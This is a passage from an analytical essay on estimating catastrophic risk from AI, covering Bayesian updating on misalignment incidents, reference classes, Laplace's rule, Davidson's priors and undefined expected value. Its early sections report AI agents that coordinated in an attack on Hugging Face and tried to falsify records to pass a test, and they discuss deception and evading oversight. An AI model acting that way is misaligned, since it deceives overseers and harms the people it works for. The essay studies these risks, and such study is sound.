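In the first case, the evidence can't distinguish late failure from moderate difficulty. The two hypotheses start out equally probable and would stay so even after a hundred more incidents that both predict equally well. In the second case, the evidence can't distinguish late failure from easy alignment, so a long run of good behaviour would be no reason to favour easy alignment.

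This can even determine whether the evidence raises or lowers the estimated risk. Suppose the chance that misaligned AI destroys nearly all of the future's value is 2% if alignment is easy, 20% if it is moderately hard and 60% if it fails late. With only the first two hypotheses, the evidence raises the overall risk from 11% to 14%. With all three, the risk starts at 27%, then rises to 32% in the first case but falls to about 26% in the second. Two forecasters who agree on every fact about present systems and start with the same credences could therefore update in opposite directions.

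Even forecasters who consider late failure unlikely can't ignore it. If a forecaster initially gives it a 10% probability and divides the rest equally, its probability rises to only 13% in the first case, but it accounts for nearly two fifths of the 20% total risk.

### From weaker systems to stronger ones

One of Anthropic's arguments against severe hidden misalignment in its current models extrapolates from earlier models, in which it found none. Its *Risk Report* notes that this reasoning is limited because a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked the argument from outside in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked from the report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though they say that it redacted nothing and that their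 conclusions didn't change.

A model's behaviour is good evidence about a slightly more capable model with a similar design and training, but small differences add up over many generations. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the risk from Mythos 5.2 is low, but he worries about Anthropic's habit of assessing each model by its differences from the last. Each change may seem too small to invalidate the inference from the previous model, so people could keep relying on that inference long after it stopped being valid. If each of ten releases raised the risk by 20%, for example, the final risk would be about six times the original.

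Better behaviour doesn't guarantee lower risk either. If the next generation misbehaves a tenth as often but causes twenty times as much damage each time, the expected damage doubles. Larger numbers of agents are also harder to assess, because most tests examine one at a time. Anthropic found that teams of agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents, and the attack on Hugging Face depended on cooperation between agents, which testing any one of them alone could not have shown.

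On a hopeful reading of the record, failures stay limited in kind and developers can repair them. Barak takes this view when he describes present misalignment as bounded. Anthropic's assessment of its four incidents fits this view fairly well. The company found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight, and it doesn't consider the incidents a new kind of misalignment. Newer models also did better in its reconstruction, though a rate of 30% is still high.

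Others see the incidents as early signs of something worse. AISI says they show a trend that needs immediate attention, and that deception in pursuit of a goal was largely theoretical until recently. Even good results from weaker systems would do little to reassure Soares, because he expects researchers to face some of the lethal problems without an advanced AI to study.

The Hugging Face attack is the hardest evidence to reconcile with the hopeful reading, because the agents coordinated and tried to falsify records. But they were trying to pass a test, and no one has shown that they sought power for its own sake. This suggests a kind of partial alignment in which a system pursues its task or score and disregards almost everyone. Such a system with superhuman ability could cause anything from a disaster that people survive to extinction, depending on the task and who set it.

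Of the two readings, only Barak's is easy to refute. If he is right, future incidents should still involve recognisable tasks and become rarer as developers correct them. A single well-documented case of an AI secretly pursuing a long-term aim of its own would be strong evidence against his reading. Test results could improve for years without refuting Soares's reading, because he expects the decisive failures to come from systems more capable than any that researchers have tested.

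## Assigning probabilities to events without precedent

There is no record of a civilisation that built superintelligence, and even a complete record of how present AI systems behave would not provide one. Weather forecasters can compare thousands of forecasts with the weather and correct their methods, but people who forecast the long-run future don't get such feedback in time to use it. They may also leave out outcomes that nobody has thought of. They can still use information from similar past events, or try to work out how far to trust an estimate that no record supports.

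### Reference classes

A reference class is a set of past cases used to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case, based on how often it occurred in the set. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of car insurance. An insurer might start with the accident records of all drivers in a city, then narrow the class by age and type of car. Different choices might change the estimate by 20%, a difference small enough for insurers to accept. Political events are harder to classify. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock points out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion.

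For an AI takeover, one candidate reference class is species that a more capable species has displaced. It includes horses, giant pandas and farmed chickens, whose fates range from near-extinction to something that may be worse than extinction, so it gives some reason to take the intermediate outcomes seriously. It doesn't give their probabilities, because the frequency of each outcome depends on whether we count chickens as one species or as tens of billions of animals a year. These species also didn't build humans or choose how to train them, as humans do with AI.

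Past seizures of power are a natural reference class for estimating the probability of a human takeover. Many people have seized control of a country, but nobody has seized the whole world. Past dictators needed officials and soldiers who could disobey them, and the dictators eventually died. AI could remove both limits. These cases may therefore be a fair guide to how often people try to seize power, but a poor guide to how long an AI-backed dictatorship would last.

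Narayanan and Kapoor think that none of the proposed reference classes, such as extinct animals, the industrial revolution or accidents with mass deaths, helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether people will develop superintelligence and whether they will lose control of it. Extrapolating from smaller harms doesn't solve the problem either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal considers a trend line for deaths caused by AI. There have been too few deaths to establish one. If there were enough, the line would probably imply a very low chance of extinction, but that estimate would apply only to AI like today's.

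Scientists can estimate how often very large asteroids hit Earth by extrapolating from small impacts, because they have observed thousands of them and understand how the frequency of impacts changes with their energy. No comparable law connects the damage that a chatbot does with the damage that a superintelligence might do.

### Laplace's rule

If an event has never happened, its observed frequency is zero, but that doesn't make it impossible. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

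(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

The rule assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that all values of this chance from 0 to 1 are equally likely before the first trial. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Someone who has seen the sun rise on three mornings and knows nothing else about it should be 80% confident that it will rise on the fourth.

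In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) applies the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. AI research began in earnest in 1956, so by the end of 2020 there had been 64 years without success. The rule gives AGI a 1 in 66 chance of arriving in 2021 and about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2036.

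This calculation treats each year as a trial, but a trial could just as well last a month. Before any evidence, the rule implies a chance of *n*/(*n* + 1) that at least one of the first *n* trials will succeed. Dividing the same first ten years into more trials therefore raises the estimated chance of success within them.

| Length of a trial | AGI in the first ten years | AGI by 2036, given none by 2020 |
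|---|---|---|
| Two years | 83% | 19.5% |
| One year | 91% | 19.8% |
| One month | 99% | 20.0% |

All the figures in the middle column are absurd, since ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly. The figures in the last column hardly differ because 64 years of failure outweigh the starting assumption. They change much more if a trial is defined as something other than a period of time. When Davidson counts each year of work by one researcher as a trial, Laplace's rule gives AGI a 71% chance by 2036.

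The choice matters even more for human extinction. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years. The second and third rows of the next table use Davidson's count of 11 ambitious technologies that scientific fields achieved and his assumption that two past developments transformed work and society.

| What counts as a trial | Trials humanity has survived | Chance of extinction at the next one |
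|---|---|---|
| A century | 3,000 | 1 in 3,002 |
| An ambitious new technology | 11 | 1 in 13 |
| A development that transforms society | 2 | 1 in 4 |
| The arrival of something more intelligent than humans | 0 | 1 in 2 |

Superintelligence could count as the next trial in any of the last three rows, and it would arrive in some century. The bottom row seems to describe the event best, but with no trials the rule gives one half for any question, so the 1 in 2 comes entirely from the starting assumption.

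### Davidson's repair

Davidson keeps the basic method but replaces Laplace's starting assumption with one based on some knowledge of the world. A forecaster chooses when to start counting, what counts as a trial, and the probability that the first trial succeeds. The forecaster also chooses a number of "virtual successes", which determines how firmly to hold that first probability. If the first-trial probability is 1/*N* and there are *v* virtual successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds after *n* failures is

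1/(*N* + *n*/*v*).

Laplace's rule is the special case where *N* is 2 and *v* is 1. If *N* is 100 and *v* is 1, a hundred failures lower the chance from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. With ten virtual successes (*v* = 10), the same failures lower it only to 1 in 110, because the forecaster was more confident in the initial estimate. Davidson prefers values of *v* between 0.5 and 1.

The first-trial probability affects the result most, and he estimates it from four reference classes. The last column shows the formula's result with one virtual success and each year since 1956 counted as a trial.

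| Reference class | First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000, with an optimistic estimate of 1/50 | Above 0.5%, up to 12% |
| Major technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 9% |
| Developments that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 8% |
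| Famous mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | About 6% |

Davidson considers the first class the most informative. The conjectures have the best data, but he doubts that solving one is much like developing AGI. He settles on about 1 in 300, which gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Giving some weight to versions that count growth in research effort or computing power instead of years raises his central estimate to 8%. Other choices he finds plausible give estimates from 1% to 18%.

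This method removes the problem that predictions depend on the length of a trial. A forecaster might decide, for example, that AGI should have had a 10% chance of arriving in the first 20 years of research. If each trial lasts a month instead of a year, the forecaster lowers the first-trial probability to keep that 10%, and later predictions barely change.

Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out that someone who starts counting trials in ancient times would have to treat AGI as at least as likely then as now. Davidson's model addresses this problem by giving early years less weight, based on population size or the rate of economic growth. A commenter on the article's forum version objected that there is no clear-cut "first trial" and called the model useless.

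Davidson intended the result as a starting point. He deliberately built the model without considering how close researchers seem to be to AGI, and he published it before ChatGPT existed, so 8% is not a current forecast.

He also designed the model to estimate when AGI will arrive, not how good its effects will be. Someone could use the same formula for the chance that superintelligence leads to a mostly-great future, but no trials have taken place. With *n* at 0, the formula returns 1/*N*, the number the forecaster put in. Reference classes could help in choosing that number, but there is no record of failures to correct a bad choice.

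### The chance that the argument is wrong

Someone who has no frequencies may rely on an argument instead. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an argument gives the probability of an event only on the assumption that the argument is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A).

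Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its reasoning looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the reader gives the catastrophe a 1 in 1,000 chance. The chance that the report is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million. The total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

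A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw may be generous. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals do. Many flawed papers never reach retraction. They divide possible errors into inadequate theories, inadequate models and mistakes in calculation, which gives

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C),

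where T and M mean that the theory and the model are adequate and C means that the calculations are correct. Errors in calculation alone are common. One study found that about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were wrong, mostly because of rounding and copying.

Arguments about superintelligence depend on much less settled theories than these papers do. Suppose any such argument has a 20% chance of being unsound, and that the risk of extinction is 10% if the argument is unsound. An argument for a 0.1% risk then supports an estimate of about 2.1%, one for 5% supports 6%, and one for 95% supports 78%. The correction hardly changes the moderate figure but greatly changes the extreme ones. It should apply only to the figure an argument produces, since a forecaster's overall probability should already include this doubt.

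The same reasoning applies to claims that intermediate outcomes are very unlikely. For example, an argument that outcomes fall into two clusters might give intermediate outcomes a 1% probability. If the argument has a 30% chance of being unsound, and intermediate outcomes would have a 40% probability in that case, their overall probability is about 13%.

A second argument for the same conclusion helps if it could fail only for different reasons than the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. But arguments about AI often share assumptions, such as that future systems will have stable goals, and a mistake in a shared assumption would undermine every argument that relies on it.

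Estimating P(X | not A) requires judgement, because the formula doesn't give its value and the argument that might have given it is assumed to have failed.

### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. A state that restricts people's freedom, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, owes them a justification that goes beyond a controversial guess. They say a forecaster could justify a probability with past frequencies, a reliable theory or a record of good judgement. But they think there is no suitable reference class of past events, and that the risk from AI depends too much on politics and technological progress for a theory like the one used to predict asteroid impacts.

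The remaining option is to rely on judgement, but forecasters disagree widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to be visible on the tournament's graph. Narayanan and Kapoor say that 12% is at least 100 times as high as those superforecasters' figures.

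They also argue that a good track record wouldn't show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, while another does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities of the events are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the second forecaster is wrong about one event in a hundred, by at most one percentage point. Telling the two apart would take around a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, which scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Under another common rule, the Brier score, it would take around a trillion.

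This result depends on the mix of questions. Someone who suspected the bias could detect it by asking only about rare events. A forecaster who gave 1% to each of 1,000 independent events would expect about ten of them to happen. If the true chance of each was one in a million, almost certainly none would happen, an outcome with a probability of only 1 in 23,000 if the forecaster's figures were right. But a forecaster who is good at judging rare floods may still be bad at judging extinction from AI.

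Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most published figures are too high. They point out that AI experts are self-selected and that people who worry about existential risk may be more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also gives forecasters an incentive to make higher estimates, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons for underestimation because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict AI.

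They worry that even a small probability can justify drastic measures. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and far more counting future generations. They recommend policies that would make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They don't object to forecasts of AI's economic effects or of its performance on well-chosen tests.

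*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of rough probabilities by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*. Before the shuttle's fatal launch in 1986, engineers warned about it even though they had no large statistical trials to support them. NASA still had to decide whether to launch. When doing nothing is also a choice, people have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities.

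One can often infer from a government's decision something about the probability it is acting on. Suppose a rule would cost $100 billion and halve the risk of a catastrophe that would do $100 trillion of damage. The rule is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.2%. A government that rejects it purely because of the cost is acting as if the risk were lower, even if no official writes down a number. But a government could also reject the rule because it violates people's rights or would backfire, and neither reason implies that the risk is low.

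Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that a policy should work well whether the risk is high or negligible. That seems right, though it doesn't support either restricting AI development or leaving it unrestricted.

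Another reader asked what people who give a probability are assuming about efforts to reduce the risk. For asteroids, one can estimate the danger if nobody tries to deflect them. The reader saw no such baseline for AI, and Christiano similarly doubted that "no effort" has a clear meaning. A policymaker needs to know how much an intervention would change the risk, which p(doom) doesn't measure.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, argues that numerical forecasts make people accountable, because others can see who keeps making accurate predictions about AI progress. It recommends using numerical forecasts alongside scenarios and qualitative predictions. This is a good defence of forecasts about the next few years, but a forecast of extinction can't be checked until it is too late to use the result.

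### Ranges instead of single numbers

A forecaster who can't justify one number could report a range. Imprecise probabilities represent a person's beliefs as a set of distributions, each of which the evidence allows. These distributions aren't weighted by likelihood, so they have no average. Bates also replaced single estimates with ranges, but he gave every value in a range its own probability, so his method still produces one average risk.

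On a common decision rule, one option is better than another only if it has a higher expected value on every distribution in the set. The tournament's median estimates for extinction from AI, 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts, can serve as the ends of a range. A policy that is worth its cost when the risk is above 0.1% is then worth adopting under this rule. The rule can't settle whether to adopt a policy that needs a risk above 1%, because that policy is worth its cost at 3% but not at 0.38%. A more cautious rule compares options by their worst expected values, but applying it requires deciding what counts as worst, since wasted money and extra risk both count against a policy.

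Giving a range is more honest than giving a single number when evidence is weak, but someone still has to choose the endpoints. Justifying 3% as an endpoint is no easier than justifying it as a single estimate. A range wide enough to satisfy everybody may be too wide to show whether any important policy is worthwhile.

### Cluelessness

The same problem affects the value of the future. The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two kinds of cluelessness about an action's consequences. In simple cases, such as whether a short delay today will lead to a better or worse person being born centuries later, each possible effect has an equally plausible opposite, so equal probabilities seem reasonable. In complex cases, there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Slowing AI research looks like a complex case, since delay might allow better safety work or give less careful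 developers time to catch up.

*Axiological Cluelessness* (Kruus, 2025), a preprint, applies the idea to the whole long-term future. It defines strong axiological cluelessness as complete ignorance of whether the future thousands to billions of years from now will have positive or negative value, and the weak form as ignorance serious enough that decisions should take it into account. It cites as evidence Tetlock's finding that the accuracy of experts' political predictions falls towards chance after about five years. Estimates of the future's value, by contrast, often assume that lives will be good on average for 100 million years or more.

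Kruus argues that someone with the strong form should use a distribution symmetrical around zero, because every utopia has an equally plausible dystopian counterpart. The expected value of the far future is then zero, and preventing extinction matters only for the people who would die. Kruus tests this on a proposal to spend $250 billion on reducing biological risks by 1%. In one model that counts future generations, the cost is between 13 cents and $5 per year of life saved. If only the present population counts, the cost is $32 to $126 in Kruus's table, but $3,125 to $12,500 by his formula. The table appears to use 0.99, the share of the risk that remains, instead of 0.01, the share removed. The correction strengthens his conclusion, because he estimates the cost for leading global health charities at about $100.

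The assumption of symmetry is doubtful. A utopia and the dystopia that mirrors it needn't be equally likely, because more people try to create good lives than bad ones. Symmetry also leaves the shape of the distribution mostly undetermined. An expected value of 0 could come from a future certain to be worth 0, the same as extinction, or from an even chance of the best feasible future, worth 1, and a terrible one, worth −1.

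Weak cluelessness can make almost no difference to a decision or leave it undecided, depending on whether a forecaster represents it with a single probability or a range. In one of Kruus's models, with 10²⁴ future people, the future's expected value reaches the equivalent of 10¹⁴ good lives if the chance of a positive future is just 50.00000001%. With only 10¹⁴ future people, reaching that value requires a 100% chance. With the larger population and a single probability of 51%, preventing extinction looks enormously valuable. If the forecaster can say only that the probability lies between 49% and 51%, the expected value runs from about −10²² to 10²² lives, and the forecaster can't say whether survival is better than extinction. Making a good future more likely, without affecting survival, would still be an improvement for every probability in the range, but the forecaster could also be clueless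 about which actions would do that.

### Outcomes nobody has imagined

Cluelessness concerns how to weigh the possibilities a person can describe, whereas unawareness means that some possibilities are missing from the description. Someone in 1900 who listed the possible causes of human extinction would not have included nuclear weapons or misaligned AI. Kruus cites the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that this limit is partly logical, because the course of history depends on future discoveries, and to know a discovery in advance would be to have already made it.

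Popper's argument shows that people can't predict what a discovery will be, but they can still assign some probability to a discovery that changes everything. Strictly, a distribution over value also leaves out no outcomes, since any future, however strange, has some value. The seven bins used by Soares and Bensinger cover them all. The problem is that people decide how much probability to put in each bin by imagining particular futures.

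Suppose Ada, the invented forecaster whose distribution has a mean of about 0.23, assigns a 30% chance to futures of a kind she hasn't considered. If she has no idea where the average value of those futures falls between −1 and 1, her overall mean could be anywhere from −0.14 to 0.46. She could instead keep the mean at 0.23 by assuming that unimagined futures resemble the ones she has considered, but those are a biased sample, because people more easily imagine futures that resemble stories they know.

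### A future with no expected value

A forecaster might overcome all these problems, settle on one precise distribution, and still find that it has no mean. Wilkinson (2022) argues in *The unexpected value of the future* that the distribution over the value of humanity's future has no mean if value adds up across people and times.

The Pasadena game shows how a distribution can lack an expected value. It pays 2 with probability 1/2, −2 with probability 1/4, 8/3 with probability 1/8, and so on, with increasingly large gains and losses. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …. The sum approaches about 0.69 in this order, but reordering the terms can make it approach any number. Since the outcomes have no natural order, the game has no expected value.

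Wilkinson grants that a person could reasonably give no credence to anyone ever playing this game. His main argument instead uses a model of the far future. Suppose humanity spreads into clusters so far apart that no disaster can affect them all. In any period, each cluster is at least as likely to found new ones as to die out. Added together, the clusters could then exist for an enormous number of years. The average year might be good or bad, so the total value could be enormously positive or negative.

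He approximates the result with a distribution that he calls the Aquila game, whose density at value *v* is

*p*(*v*) = *a*/(*b* + |*v*|^(3/2)),

where *a* and *b* are positive constants. Extreme values are unlikely, but their probability falls too slowly to offset their size. The positive half of the distribution contributes an infinite amount to the mean and the negative half an infinite negative amount, and the two have no defined sum.

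Only one future in ten thousand is worth more than 1 on the value scale. Suppose that above 1, the probability of exceeding a value *v* falls in proportion to 1/√*v*, as in the Aquila game. Futures worth between 1 and 100 million then add about 1 to the mean, although their combined probability is below 0.01%. Raising the upper limit to 10 billion increases that contribution to about 10. The mean therefore depends on the cutoff, and there is no obvious cutoff to choose.

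Physical limits may rule out such growth. Wilkinson replies that nobody knows this for certain, and that any nonzero chance of such growth is enough, because the mean is still undefined when the Aquila game is mixed with an ordinary distribution. This seems absurd, because we then couldn't use standard expected value theory to conclude that saving a child's life is better than doing nothing, or even that two breakfast cereals with identical effects on the future are equally good.

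Counting extreme outcomes for less than their full value can avoid the problem. In the Aquila game, taking the cube root of every value while keeping its sign gives a finite mean. The square root, Wilkinson's example, narrowly fails to do so. Any moral view that sets both upper and lower limits on value also avoids the problem. But these solutions require an attitude to risk that some people reject, and Wilkinson wants to keep risk neutrality.

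His alternative, Invariant Value Theory, cuts off the most extreme outcomes at each end of the distribution and then lets the cuts shrink. If *v*(*P*) is the value below which the future falls with probability *P*, the theory replaces the mean with

lim(ε → 0) ∫ *v*(*P*) d*P*, taken from ε to 1 − ε.

If ε is 0.01, the calculation ignores the worst 1% and best 1% of outcomes. An earlier proposal by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran cuts the distribution at fixed values, −*n* and *n*, so its result can depend on which outcome counts as zero. Cutting by probability avoids this. To compare two options, Wilkinson applies the same procedure to the difference between their values at each *P*. Adding a benefit of 5 to every outcome then makes an option better by exactly 5, and two identical options are rated equal.

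A symmetrical Aquila game is worth its median, 0, but if good futures are even slightly more likely than bad ones, its value is infinite. Let *a*₁ replace *a* for positive values and *a*₂ replace it for negative values. For small ε, the calculation then gives roughly 4(*a*₁² − *a*₂²)/ε, which grows without limit as ε shrinks. Even a tiny reduction in extinction risk would then be worth more than any finite benefit to people alive today. If bad futures were slightly more likely, reducing that risk would be infinitely bad.

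The rule restores comparisons between options, but its recommendations depend on the sign of a small difference in the most remote part of the distribution, where evidence is weakest and where Kruus thinks people may know nothing. Wilkinson thinks any risk-neutral theory must imply such verdicts in these cases. Someone who finds them incredible has a reason to give up either risk neutrality or the assumption that value adds up without limit.

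A forecaster can estimate the probabilities of particular outcomes even when the distribution has no mean. The Aquila game, for example, has a well-defined median and a definite probability of exceeding any given value. A forecaster could therefore accept Wilkinson's model and still report the probability of extinction, of a mostly-great future, or of any outcome between them.
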